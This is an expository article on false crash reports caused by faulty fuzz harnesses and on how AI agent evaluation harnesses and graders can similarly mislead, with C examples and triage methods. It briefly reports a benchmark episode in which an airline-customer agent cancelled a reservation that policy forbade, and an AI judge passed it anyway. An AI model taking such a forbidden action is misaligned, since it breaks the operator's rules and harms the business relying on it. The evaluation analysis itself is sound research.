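# False alarms from fuzz harnesses, and whether AI evaluation harnesses have the same problem

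## Fuzzing, test oracles and AI evaluation harnesses

Fuzzing tests software by automatically running it on huge numbers of random or partly random inputs and watching for crashes. Security engineers use it mainly on C and C++ code, where one misplaced read or write in memory can create a security vulnerability. Much of that code is in libraries, which are collections of functions (for decoding images, say, or for geometry) that run only when another program calls them. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 libraries. *No Harness, No Problem*, by Sherman and Nagy, describes it as the largest effort of its kind.

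A library cannot run by itself, so somebody has to write a small program, called a fuzz harness, that turns the random bytes into calls. If the harness makes a call that the library's rules forbid, the library can crash even if it has no defect, and the crash report looks much like the report of a real bug. People who test AI models rely on similar software, called an evaluation harness, which gives a model tasks, records what the model does, grades the result and computes a score. Errors in this harness may also be mistaken for the model's behaviour.

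### One fuzzing cycle

libFuzzer, a fuzzing engine from the LLVM compiler project, is a convenient example because its interface is so small. The engine starts from a corpus, a folder of sample inputs. It takes one of these and mutates it: it flips a bit, changes or deletes a few bytes, or splices two samples together. It passes the result to the harness, and the harness calls the library. Meanwhile extra instructions, which the compiler has inserted into the library, record which blocks of code the run reaches. An input that reaches a block no earlier input had reached goes into the corpus, and later mutations can start from it. In this way random changes work deeper and deeper into the code. The name for the technique is coverage-guided fuzzing.

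The documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer* includes a toy example in which the function under test deliberately crashes if its input begins with "HI!", which it checks one character at a time. Random guessing would produce those three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries. Starting with no sample inputs, the fuzzer logged new coverage at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and its last progress line before the crash was for input 1,832. It then saved the three bytes that caused the crash to a file so that anyone can replay it.

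Many memory errors do not crash a program at once. A read just past the end of a buffer may return a harmless neighbouring byte, and the program keeps running. Engineers therefore compile the library with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when the fault occurs. A standard one is LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*. According to its documentation, it catches reads and writes outside a buffer, use of memory after the program has freed it, and attempts to free the same memory twice, and it typically makes the program run at half speed. Its report gives the kind of fault and the chain of function calls that led to it. For freed memory, the report also shows where the program allocated and freed it.

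According to the same documentation, AddressSanitizer "does not produce false alarms". This is fair as a claim about memory, because the bad read or write did happen. But AddressSanitizer's report contains only clues about whether the library or the harness caused it.

### The harness itself

A libFuzzer harness is one function with a fixed name, which the engine calls once per input. The sketch below is for an invented image library.

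```c++
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *bytes, size_t len) {
  if (len < 2) return 0;
  int scale = 1 + bytes[0] % 8;                          // parse the bytes
  Image *img = image_decode(bytes + 1, len - 1, scale);  // call the library
  if (img == NULL) return 0;                             // handle the error
  image_free(img);                                       // release the memory
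  return 0;
}
```

The comments follow the four duties that Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) assign to a harness in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*. A harness must parse raw bytes into arguments of the right type, call the library's functions in a sensible order, handle errors without crashing, and release everything it has allocated before it returns. Here the first byte becomes a scale between 1 and 8, and the remaining bytes become the picture. If the decoder rejects the picture, as it will with most random bytes, the harness returns without reporting an error.

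The engine makes these calls inside a single process, so any state left by one call is still there for the next. For that reason, LLVM advises authors to avoid changing global state, to keep the function as deterministic as they can, and to accept any input, including an empty or enormous one. libFuzzer's original developers have since moved on to another engine, and its maintainers now promise little beyond fixes for important bugs. The interface remains useful because other fuzzers can call the same function without libFuzzer.

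### Test oracles and the oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever software testers use to judge whether a program's behavior, such as a crash, is a bug. The term goes back to a 1978 work by William Howden. In a 1981 passage, which Michael Bolton reproduces on the testing site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking a program's output. It could be a table of known values, a calculation by hand, or an informal description of what the program should do.

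Often nobody has such a mechanism. Elaine Weyuker addressed this case in *On Testing Nontestable Programs* (1982). One remedy she suggested, according to a 2008 paper by Howden, was to write a second program, perhaps simpler and slower, to check the first. She also observed that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between -1 and 1, so an answer of 4.2 must be wrong.

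*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, reviewed 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. It defined the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Researchers had made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but much less in checking the outputs.

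The survey also supplies exact definitions. Let *a* be a record of what a tester did to a program and what the tester then observed. An oracle *D* maps such records to true (acceptable) or false, and may give no answer for some of them. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that is always right. Then:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, so that everything the oracle accepts is in fact correct.
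- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, so that the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

An unsound oracle misses errors, and an incomplete one flags correct behaviour as wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on Cem Kaner's website, calls the first mistake a miss and the second a false alarm. Barr and colleagues hold that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete, so a tester who reduces one kind of mistake should watch for the other.

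### Why a crash is a cheap verdict

Fuzzing avoids the oracle problem by using what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, which relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that buffer overflows are nearly always errors. Nobody has to write a specification or even know what the library is for. The rule also covers almost every input, which matters when there are millions of inputs that nobody has looked at.

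Howden classes crash checks as necessity oracles, which return either "invalid" or "unknown". A crash counts as proof of incorrect behaviour, but a run without one doesn't show that the program is correct, since a decoder that turns every picture upside down would also pass. Howden's definition concerns a program and its input with no harness between them, so what follows is an inference from it.

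Library authors promise correct behaviour only to callers who keep to the library's contract, the rules on what to pass to each function and in what order. Write *C* for "the harness is sound and kept to the contract", *L* for "the library is correct" and *K* for "a crash occurred". The promise is then

(*C* ∧ *L*) ⇒ ¬*K*.

A crash therefore means that something is wrong with the harness, the library, or both. A tester can conclude that the library is faulty only after establishing that the harness is correct.

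Suppose the sketch above passed `len` to the decoder instead of `len - 1`. The decoder reads as many bytes as its caller specifies, so it would read one byte past the end of the buffer. AddressSanitizer would halt the program and correctly report an out-of-bounds read inside `image_decode`, but the mistake would be in the harness and the library would have no bug.

A harness can misuse a real library in many ways. For example, libGEOS, a geometry library that Sherman and Nagy examined, has a set-up function, and a harness that skips it will crash later when another function touches uninitialised memory. Sherman and Nagy write that developers virtually always dismiss such crashes because real applications would hardly ever trigger them. When Sheng and colleagues approached the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-generated harnesses, the main worry they heard was about trust. Earlier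 tools had sent the maintainers many reports with legitimate-looking sanitizer traces for crashes that the harness had caused. The same paper cites earlier work in which such false reports ran as high as 94 percent.

### One AI evaluation

An evaluation of an AI agent has more parts, but they correspond fairly well to those of a fuzzing run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines most of them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) includes an episode that illustrates them. Im used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop.

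An AI evaluation begins with a task, a single test with fixed inputs and criteria for success. In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, but the airline's policy does not allow it, so the agent should refuse. A second language model plays the customer. The scaffold is the program that lets the model under test act as an agent. It passes on the customer's messages, offers tools such as `cancel_reservation`, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Those calls change the environment, which here is a database of bookings. The transcript records every message and tool call.

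The benchmark's own grader compares the final state of the database with a stored correct state, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when no booking exists. In Im's episode, the agent cancelled the reservation, so the database no longer matched and the grader failed the attempt. Im also had a second language model judge the transcript, as companies do with deployed agents when there is no stored answer. The conversation had ended politely, and the judge passed it. The two graders disagreed on almost half of Im's 2,160 episodes.

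Last, the evaluation harness combines the verdicts into an aggregate score. Since a model's output varies from run to run, testers usually make several attempts at each task. They can then report the chance of at least one pass in *k* attempts (pass@k) or the chance of passing all *k* (pass^k). If the attempts are independent and the agent passes each with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, pass@k is about 98 percent and pass^k about 42 percent. Neither figure identifies the attempt where something went wrong, whereas a fuzzer reports an individual crash with the input that caused it. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fault in the evaluation software may appear only as a small shift in the score.

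Researchers on AI evaluation have begun to compare it with software testing. Im calls benchmark scoring a test oracle and adds that an oracle that always returns a verdict may still return an invalid one. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes the earlier τ-bench in testing terms. The tasks are the test cases, the simulated customer generates the inputs, and the reward function, τ-bench's grader, is the oracle. Chen objects that benchmark users treat the reward function as the definition of success and so never test it. Unlike a crash check, which applies one rule to all programs, stored answers are a separate small specification for each task, and people can get any one of them wrong.

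### Harness, false positive and other terms

"Harness" has at least three meanings in this literature. Fuzzing researchers use it for the code between the fuzzer and the library, also called a fuzz driver or fuzz target. Zhao and colleagues use "evaluation harness" for software whose main purpose is to run evaluations, and distinguish it from the benchmark, which supplies the tasks and the right answers. Anthropic also uses "harness" in that sense, but calls the program around the model an "agent harness". Below, "fuzz harness" and "evaluation harness" have the first two meanings, and "scaffold" means the program around the model. The distinction matters somewhat in practice because a test of an agent measures the model and scaffold together.

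"False positive" is more misleading because it can mean opposite mistakes. A fuzzer looks for bugs, so its false positive is a report of a bug that does not exist, whereas a grader usually looks for success, so its false positive is an undeserved pass. The terms below avoid this ambiguity.

| | In fuzzing | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour, bad verdict | false alarm | false failure |
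| Bad behaviour, no complaint | missed bug | false pass |

The judge's approval of Im's polite but forbidden cancellation is a false pass. Anthropic gives an example of a false failure from the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, where a task may require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. An agent that saves a working script elsewhere fails despite following the instructions. Safety evaluations often search for misconduct, as a fuzzer searches for bugs, and a report of misconduct that did not occur is also a false alarm.

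The two kinds of grading error can cancel out in the reported score, so an accurate score is no evidence that the grader is accurate. If *p* is the share of attempts that are correct, *f* the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects, and *g* the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts, the reported score is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*. With *p* = 0.60, *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.15, the reported score is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60, which matches the true share even though 12 percent of the verdicts are wrong.

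When a fuzz harness causes a crash, or an AI evaluation harness causes a failure, people can mistake a fault in the harness for a fault in the thing being tested. Fuzzing engineers have met this mistake often enough to measure it and build defences against it. Does it also corrupt tests of AI capability and safety, so that people mistake a defect in the grader, scaffold or environment for something the model can or cannot do, or for a disposition it has? If so, how often does it happen, does it make models look worse or better than they are, and would the defences used for fuzz harnesses work there too?

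## How a fuzz harness makes correct code crash

A C function can check very little of what its caller gives it. A pointer is only an address, so it doesn't show how many bytes follow or whether the program has initialized or freed them. Library authors put such conditions in the contract instead. When a harness breaks one, the library keeps using the bad value until a read or write goes wrong, sometimes many calls later. FuzzingBrain, a blog on an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses by Sheng and colleagues, describes this as the most confusing kind of false alarm.

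### Invalid arguments

Suppose the invented image library from the earlier sketch also has a function that gives a picture a title.

```c
image_set_title(img, (const char *)bytes);   // wrong: no terminating zero

char *title = malloc(len + 1);               // right
memcpy(title, bytes, len);
title[len] = '\0';
image_set_title(img, title);                 // the library makes its own copy
free(title);
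```

A C string has no stored length, so the standard function `strlen` measures it by reading forward until it finds the zero byte that ends it. Raw fuzzer bytes may contain no zero, in which case `strlen` reads past the end of the buffer and AddressSanitizer halts the program. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report this crash in *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (2026) among the false alarms of SynapseFlow, their harness generator, which they tried on 25 C projects.

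Some arguments are valid individually but not in combination. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023), which used GPT-3.5 to write harnesses, describes a false alarm in the PNG library libpng involving the function `png_write_png`, whose arguments must be consistent with one another. Another false alarm, in the compression library zlib, occurred only with special values. Both harnesses had passed a short trial run because most inputs did not trigger the mistake.

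A harness may also pass the result of a failed call to another function. C functions often signal failure by returning a null pointer, an address of zero that means "no object".

```c
Image *img = image_decode(bytes, len, scale);
image_rotate(img, 90);                       // wrong if decoding failed
```

Random bytes rarely form a valid picture, so a fuzzer reaches this case almost at once. In *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation*, eight of the 44 unique crashes happened because the harness passed a null pointer returned by one library call to the next.

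Misreading a return value can instead keep a harness from reaching the code it is meant to test. In a harness for the YAML library libyaml, a helper function returned 1 for success, but the harness treated 1 as failure, so it stopped after the first successful step on every valid input. According to FuzzingBrain, a one-character correction raised the number of code edges (jumps between blocks of code) that the fuzzer reached from 166 to 2,479.

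### Wrong call order

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MASFuzzer*, give an example from c-ares, a library that looks up internet addresses. A correct harness makes these calls in this order:

```c
ares_library_init(...);    // set up state shared by the whole library
ares_init(...);            // set up a channel for queries
ares_gethostbyname(...);   // look up a name
ares_destroy(...);         // release the channel
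ares_library_cleanup(...); // release the shared state
```

The compiler accepts a harness without the first line. `ares_library_init` changes global state instead of producing an object that `ares_gethostbyname` takes as an argument. A harness generator that orders calls by matching one function's output type to another's input type will therefore miss the dependency. It has to get the order from documentation, existing programs, or the library's source.

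People make this mistake too. FuzzingBrain lists a libpng harness that was already in production on OSS-Fuzz. It called libpng's functions in the wrong order and produced false crashes until the auditors repaired it.

Rules about order often come with rules about how long an object must last. To write a gzip file with a custom header, a program must call zlib's `deflateInit2`, then `deflateSetHeader`, then `deflate`, which does the compression. The header's memory must stay allocated until `deflate` has finished. If the harness frees it too early, `deflate` reads freed memory and the crash appears inside zlib.

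### Lifecycle errors

A program makes a lifecycle error when it uses an object before setting it up, uses it after releasing it, or releases it twice. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a correct lifecycle with j40, a library for JPEG XL pictures. `j40_from_memory` sets up an image object from raw bytes. Other functions then get a frame from the image, pixels from the frame and rows from the pixels, and `j40_free` releases the image. A harness that asks for a frame before calling `j40_from_memory`, or for a row after calling `j40_free`, breaks the contract even if every argument has the right type.

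Double frees are harder to avoid because the harness may be trying to clean up properly. Some library functions take over an object that the caller passes in, and release it themselves later. In the invented library, a canvas might do this with its picture:

```c
Image  *img = image_decode(bytes, len, scale);
Canvas *cv  = canvas_new();
canvas_set_image(cv, img);   // the canvas now manages img
canvas_free(cv);             // releases the canvas and img
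image_free(img);             // wrong: releases img again
```

Without the two canvas lines in the middle, the last line would be needed to prevent a leak. The type of `canvas_set_image` doesn't show that responsibility for the picture has moved. AddressSanitizer reports the second release and shows where the first happened, and both are inside library functions. Four of SynapseFlow's nine false alarms were lifecycle errors, and Zhang and colleagues give this same error as their example, a harness that frees what the library already manages.

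They also sorted the false alarms of three rival generators on the same projects. The four tools together produced 117, of which 62 were violations of a function's contract, 38 were lifecycle errors, and 17 were unsafe memory operations by the harness. All 117 came from machine-written harnesses and one team did the sorting, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. Still, a check that looks only at argument types would catch few of the lifecycle errors, which are about a third of the total.

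A harness that never frees an object also causes false alarms. LeakSanitizer, which usually runs alongside AddressSanitizer, reports memory that a program has lost track of without freeing. FuzzingBrain's examples include a dictionary object that a harness never freed and two harnesses for OpenVPN that produced false leak reports.

### State left over from an earlier input

Since all inputs share one process, a harness can also break the contract across two of them.

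```c++
static Decoder *dec = NULL;                // keeps its value between inputs

extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *bytes, size_t len) {
  if (dec == NULL) dec = decoder_new();
  if (decoder_feed(dec, bytes, len) < 0)
    decoder_free(dec);                     // wrong: dec keeps the old address
  return 0;
}
```

Suppose the decoder rejects input 500. The harness frees the decoder but does not set `dec` back to null. It then passes input 501 to the freed decoder, and `decoder_feed` crashes regardless of what the input contains. The fuzzer saves input 501 as the cause. When an engineer replays it alone, the new process creates a new decoder and does not crash. In the OSS-Fuzz audit, a harness for the JavaScript engine njs produced false crashes because it did not reset static state between runs.

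Sheng and colleagues turn this into a precise condition. Suppose we record the library calls that the harness makes for each input, with their exact arguments, and replay each recording in a fresh process. If no recording crashes by itself but the series of inputs crashes in a shared process, they attribute the fault to the harness. This rule seems to attribute slightly too many crashes to harnesses, since a library that damages its own global state over several correct calls would produce the same result.

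### Calls to internal functions

Libraries usually check their input in their public functions and don't repeat the checks in internal ones. A PNG file, for example, begins with a header chunk named IHDR, which libpng handles in an internal function, `png_handle_IHDR`. A harness can call that function directly so that the fuzzer's bytes reach the interesting code sooner, but it may then put libpng into a state that no PNG file could produce. If libpng then crashes, the memory error is real and the internal function does lack a check, but no application that uses the public functions can trigger the crash.

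Sheng and colleagues accept such a crash as a library bug only if a harness that uses public functions correctly can reproduce it at the same place in the code. One successful reproduction is conclusive, but a failed search may mean only that nobody has found the right input. They did not apply the rule to the production harnesses in their audit. The library's own developers wrote those harnesses, and they may have good reasons to test an internal function and can take responsibility for the result.

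### The libaom crash

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces one false alarm from the harness to the misleading report. The false alarm involved libaom, an AV1 video library that the Chromium browser uses. PromeFuzz, an earlier tool that uses a language model both to write harnesses and to judge crashes, had classified the crash as a bug in libaom.

libaom takes each picture as three blocks of memory, called planes. The Y plane holds brightness, and the U and V planes hold colour. In the I444 layout, each colour plane has one value for every pixel. The I420 layout has one colour value for each block of two by two pixels, so its colour planes are a quarter of the size. The harness takes both the layout and the dimensions from the fuzzer's input. In simplified form, the lines that matter are:

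```c++
bool small_colour = input.ConsumeBool();            // one choice from the fuzzer
img.fmt = small_colour ? AOM_IMG_FMT_I420 : AOM_IMG_FMT_I444;
img.d_w = w;                                        // even, from 16 to 1024
img.d_h = h;
img.planes[0] = (uint8_t *)malloc(w * h);           // Y
img.planes[1] = (uint8_t *)malloc(w * h / 4);       // U: enough for I420 only
img.planes[2] = (uint8_t *)malloc(w * h / 4);       // V: enough for I420 only
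aom_codec_encode(&encoder, &img, 0, 1, 0);          // crashes here
```

The allocation is correct for I420 and does not change when the fuzzer picks I444. Lyu and colleagues do not work through the sizes, but the smallest picture this harness can make, 16 by 16 pixels, shows the problem. At one byte per value, the planes take up this many bytes:

| Plane | Allocated | Needed for I420 | Needed for I444 |
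|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| U | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| V | 64 | 64 | 256 |

With I420, everything fits. With I444, the encoder copies the U plane as sixteen rows of 16 bytes. The first four rows use up the block's 64 bytes, and the fifth starts just past its end, where AddressSanitizer stops the program. The encoder did what the picture's description required. It receives only the planes' addresses, so it has to work out their size from the declared layout, and the harness declared the wrong layout.

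The sanitizer's trace lists the active functions, innermost first:

```
memcpy                       the copy that reads too far
copy_and_extend_plane        libaom
av1_copy_and_extend_frame    libaom
av1_lookahead_push           libaom
av1_receive_raw_frame        libaom
encoder_encode               libaom
aom_codec_encode             libaom, public function
LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput       the harness
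```

The stack trace contains only functions that had not yet returned. It omits the `malloc` calls that made the colour planes too small, because they finished before encoding began. Someone reading from the top passes six libaom functions before reaching the harness, and is likely to suspect `copy_and_extend_plane`, which copies planes and appears to have miscounted. The harness appears only as the caller of `aom_codec_encode`, and it made that call correctly. AddressSanitizer also records where the program allocated the block, which leads back to the harness. This is weak evidence that the harness is at fault, because ordinary applications also allocate their own pictures, and a real overflow in the encoder would leave the same record.

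The documentation of the crashing function does not settle it either. For `aom_codec_encode`, a tool like PromeFuzz would collect the rules that timestamps must increase and that a picture must have a positive duration, a supported format, and values that fit the declared bit depth. The harness obeyed all of these but broke a rule in the definition of the image layouts, which does not appear in the trace because it is not a function. To find that rule, an engineer has to compare the layout `img.fmt` contained when the program crashed with the size of the planes. FuzzAgent's crash analysis reads such values from the running program with a debugger.

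### When nobody wrote the contract down

Unlike the libaom case, many crashes aren't covered by a written rule, so whether they are bugs or misuse depends partly on what the maintainers are willing to support.

Liu and colleagues ran MASFuzzer on 12 C libraries and found 43 unique crashes. They attributed 27 to misuse of the library and reported the other 16 to developers, who confirmed 14. In six of the libraries, including c-ares and zlib, misuse caused every crash. Seventeen of the 27 misuse crashes came from calls that contradicted the documentation, for instance by passing a null pointer or a buffer size that didn't match the buffer. Liu and colleagues mention no written rule for the other ten.

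Maintainers disagree about whether a library should check for null pointers. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of libtiff, a library for TIFF images, see value in adding assertions against them. (An assertion stops the program when a stated condition is false.) The developers of libass, which draws subtitles, hold that the caller is responsible for passing valid input. Both positions are reasonable, because an assertion turns an obscure crash into a clear message but also adds code for a case that a careful caller never produces. The same harness mistake can therefore lead to an improvement in one library and a rejected report in another.

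When either the library or the harness could be blamed for a crash, researchers have to choose how to count it, and the choice changes their results a good deal. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* found 30 valid bugs among its 44 crashes, or 68 percent. It also classed the eight null-pointer crashes as "robustness issues" in the libraries rather than false alarms, and so reported an accuracy of 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Elsewhere the paper calls such crashes ineffective warnings and recommends a way of preventing them. *CKGFuzzer* (2024), another harness generator, does the opposite and by default counts every ambiguous crash as misuse of the library. Its developers checked a tenth of the misuse crashes by hand and found none misclassified. This default spares maintainers false reports, but any real bug among the ambiguous cases is likely to go unreported.

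The SynapseFlow results contain a larger disputed group. Zhang and colleagues count 31 of 40 unique crashes as genuine bugs, but 17 of the 31 are in functions that the libraries mark as unsafe, so the caller must guarantee valid arguments. If those 17 count as misuse, the share of genuine bugs falls from 78 to 35 percent. Zhang and colleagues reported the 17 to the maintainers, but separately from the seven they submitted as standard bug reports. The stricter count seems closer to the contract, since a warning that the caller must check the arguments is a written rule.

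Sometimes the fault is in the interface or its documentation. *Scheduzz* (2025) describes a harness that ran out of memory because the library had no function for releasing a certain object. The paper reasonably attributes this to the library's design, since no caller could have released the object. Two of the 102 bugs on FuzzAgent's list are classed as "Documentation". Both are in the colour-management library lcms, and the maintainers accepted them, which suggests that the code worked as intended and the documentation was wrong or incomplete. Testers can also assume that the rules for calling a library are stricter than they are. Sheng and colleagues withdrew one complaint about a harness after a maintainer told them that the library already handled the case.

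Maintainers can also apply rules that no outsider could have looked up. After their own review, Lyu and colleagues believed that 108 crashes were library bugs, but they dropped six of these when maintainers objected. One was a clear case of the harness misusing the library, which the review had missed. Maintainers acknowledged that two others showed a lack of robustness but put them outside the scope of the current release. The other three were expected behaviour under rules that the projects had never documented. In one of these three, the video library libvpx ran out of memory on an enormous picture. The maintainers closed the report because the video format permits pictures of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. At one byte per pixel, the brightness plane alone of a picture that size would take 4 GiB, so many machines would be expected to run out of memory.

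In cases like these, whether the harness kept to the contract depends on a decision by the maintainers, so an engineer could know every value in memory at the moment of the crash and still be unable to tell. Lyu and colleagues expect better models and better retrieval to reduce ordinary errors of analysis but not this kind, because the missing information is how the maintainers decide such cases in practice. The researchers propose recording each project's past decisions, such as the input sizes it accepts and the kinds of report it declines, and giving that record to the crash analyser. Until such records exist, they treat a manual check before any report goes out as part of the procedure.

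## Sorting real bugs from false ones after a crash

Triage starts with the crashing inputs the fuzzer saved and ends with a few reports to the library's maintainers. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a harness generator called ProteusFuzz produced 313,437 crashes. Its filters cut these to 439 suspected library bugs, of which four were real.

### From a crash to a report

An engineer first tries to reproduce the crash by running the same harness on the saved input in a new process. If it doesn't crash again, the original crash may have depended on timing or on state left over from an earlier input.

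Next, the engineer minimises the crash by deleting parts of the input as long as the program still fails. Generated harnesses can make many calls, so it helps to shorten the harness too. FuzzAgent does this automatically and checks that the failure keeps the same signature. But deleting a set-up call can break the library's contract, and the shortened harness might then crash in the same function for a new reason.

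The third step is to remove duplicates, since a fuzzer may save thousands of inputs that all trigger one fault. Tools usually compare stack traces. In one of their experiments, Sheng and colleagues counted two crashes as the same bug if the top three functions in the trace matched. This is quick but unreliable. *Orion* (Bazalii and Fleischer, 2025), a paper on automating the whole fuzzing workflow, gives the example of a program that frees memory without setting the pointer to null. This mistake can appear both as a use after free and as a double free, so it may be counted twice. A harness mistake and a real bug can also cause crashes in the same function, as they could in the libaom copying code, and an engineer who merges them may throw away the real bug.

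The next step, deciding whether the harness or the library caused the crash, is hard. Engineers read the trace and the source code and replay the input in a debugger. They also need a rule for what counts as misuse. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Library Fuzzing through API Relation Evolvement*, looked first at the official documentation and code comments. If these stated a condition and the harness broke it, they called the crash misuse, even if the condition was debatable. Where neither stated a condition, they looked at how existing programs call the function, and then at past bug reports. They counted one doubtful crash in the colour library lcms as a bug because the developer had already dealt with a similar problem in another function.

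The most convincing evidence that a crash is a real bug comes from reproducing it without the harness. Lyu and colleagues found 21 bugs in libaom and could trigger seven of them through the library's own command-line programs, with a crafted file or crafted arguments, so a mistake in the fuzz harness can't explain those seven.

Finally, the engineer sends the maintainers an input that reproduces the crash and an explanation of the cause. Their answer is the best available check on the engineer's verdict, but the lack of an answer is weak evidence either way. Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 projects, and 58 percent never replied. Real bugs may also go unfixed. OpenSSL's developers confirmed eight bugs found by Lin and colleagues but had not fixed them because they involved outdated functions.

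### Trial runs, traces and summaries

People can do all this for a few crashes, but harness generators produce too many to check by hand. Several tools therefore try to identify the cause automatically, and they differ mainly in the evidence they use.

PromptFuzz, the generator described in *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation*, runs each harness and fuzzes it briefly before the main campaign, discarding it if it crashes. This check rejected 20,737 harnesses in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. It relies only on whether a crash occurs early, so it misses rare mistakes, as it did with libpng and zlib. Suppose a harness breaks the contract on one input in ten million, and a one-minute trial runs a million inputs. If the inputs are independent, the harness has about a 90 percent chance of passing the trial. At the same speed, a 24-hour campaign would then trigger the mistake about 144 times.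 The check would also seem to discard a correct harness that finds a real, easily triggered bug in its first minute.

PromeFuzz instead uses a language model after a crash to judge whether it is a real bug. The model receives the stack trace and the documentation, source code and usage summaries that the tool collected in advance for the library's functions. It doesn't receive the values the program held when it crashed. The tool chooses what to retrieve based on the functions in the trace, which is why it missed the layout rule in the libaom case. ProteusFuzz extends PromeFuzz with an agent that revises the harness when coverage stops growing. Lyu and colleagues report that ProteusFuzz's developers acknowledge that the revised harnesses may stray from normal usage and that the resulting crashes are difficult to separate from real bugs.

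*CKGFuzzer* also uses a language model, which reads the harness and the relevant library code, infers a likely error pattern, and compares it with more than 100 known C and C++ vulnerabilities. It classified 168 of 199 unique crashes in eight libraries as misuse and the other 31 as bugs. Its developers checked those 31 by hand and found that 11 were real bugs. Most of the wrong verdicts came from deeply nested calls, where the model failed to track what the inner functions required. Known vulnerabilities also seem a weak guide here, because a buffer overflow looks much the same whether the library or its caller got the size wrong.

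### Constraints and callers

Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen uses language models to write harnesses for functions that existing harnesses rarely reach. Many of these are internal functions that rely on their callers to pass valid data. For example, `crxDecodePlane`, in the photo library LibRaw, takes a pointer and assumes it points to a complete image structure. One generated harness gave it up to 2,048 random bytes instead. The function used some of those bytes as memory addresses and crashed, although LibRaw itself may never call it that way.

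*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added two agents to this system. Before the harness is written, the first agent reads the target function and its callers and lists constraints on how to build each input, what values it may take, how the inputs relate to each other, and which functions must run before and after the target. For `crxDecodePlane`, it found that the pointer must lead to a valid image structure, that a set-up function must run first, and that the plane number must be less than the number of planes. The agents that write the harness then receive these constraints.

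The second agent runs after a crash. OSS-Fuzz-Gen already has a crash analyser, an agent that uses a debugger to decide whether the harness or the program caused the crash. If the analyser decides it was the program, the second agent takes the trace, the log and the analyser's explanation, and searches the source for every place that calls the crashing function. It then decides whether any path from the project's entry points could deliver the bad input. An entry point here is a non-test function that nothing else in the project calls.

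Amusuo and colleagues tried both agents on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The constraints clearly improved the harnesses. The share that satisfied every constraint rose from 38.9 to 63.1 percent, as judged by the same model. But the number of crashes fell only from 5,080 to 4,835, or 4.8 percent. (The totals row in their results gives 15 percent, which is the sum of the percentages for three subsets.) The crash analyser attributed about 70 percent of crashes to the harness, both with and without the constraints. A sample of 20 crashes suggests why the constraints prevented so few. Twelve occurred in another function that the harness called, and four happened deeper in the code than the first agent had examined.

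The check on callers had a much larger effect. It rejected 1,696 of the 2,785 crashes that the analyser had blamed on the program, or 61 percent. (The 2,785 seem to combine the runs with and without constraints, since the runs with constraints left only 1,445.) The 61 percent measures how often the checking agent overruled the analyser. It would equal the share of false alarms removed only if the checking agent were always right, but Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 of its analyses and considered ten reliable. In five of the others it had looked for the crash in the wrong place, and many of the errors began with a vague or mistaken explanation from the analyser.

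They also ran the second agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same verdict every time for 68 percent of them. Nearly all the consistent verdicts were "false alarm". This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because an agent that rejected every crash would also be perfectly consistent. When the researchers removed the step-by-step instructions from the prompt, the results differed in 60 percent of cases.

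Some of the disagreements were about what counts as a real bug. One run accepted a crash because three public functions could trigger it, while another rejected the same crash because the project always used those functions correctly. For a library, the first answer seems better, since most of its callers are other people's programs. The same problem affects an example that Amusuo and colleagues present as a success. The function `flexbuffers::GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer has at least two. The agent rejected the crash because the project's own program, `flatc`, always verifies the buffer first. An outside program that skipped the verification could still crash, and whether that would be a bug depends on whether the library is meant to handle unverified buffers safely.

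### Values from the running program

FuzzAgent, Lyu and colleagues' own system, examines what was in memory. It shortens the harness and replays the crash. A language model then selects the values that matter, and a debugger extracts them along with the fields of the objects involved and the buffer boundaries. Next, the system looks for rules that apply to those values, including rules about things that do not appear on the trace. It marks each rule as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and uses the unresolved ones to decide what to look up next. If it can link a violation to something the harness did, it reports misuse and sends a correction to the agent that writes harnesses. If the library received valid objects and still failed, FuzzAgent keeps the crash as a candidate bug.

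FuzzAgent started from 1,098 crash reports and kept 128 candidates. Manual review rejected 26 of them, including six that Lyu and colleagues dropped after hearing from maintainers. In 12 of the other 20 cases, FuzzAgent had failed to find the relevant rule in the documentation, and in the remaining eight it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

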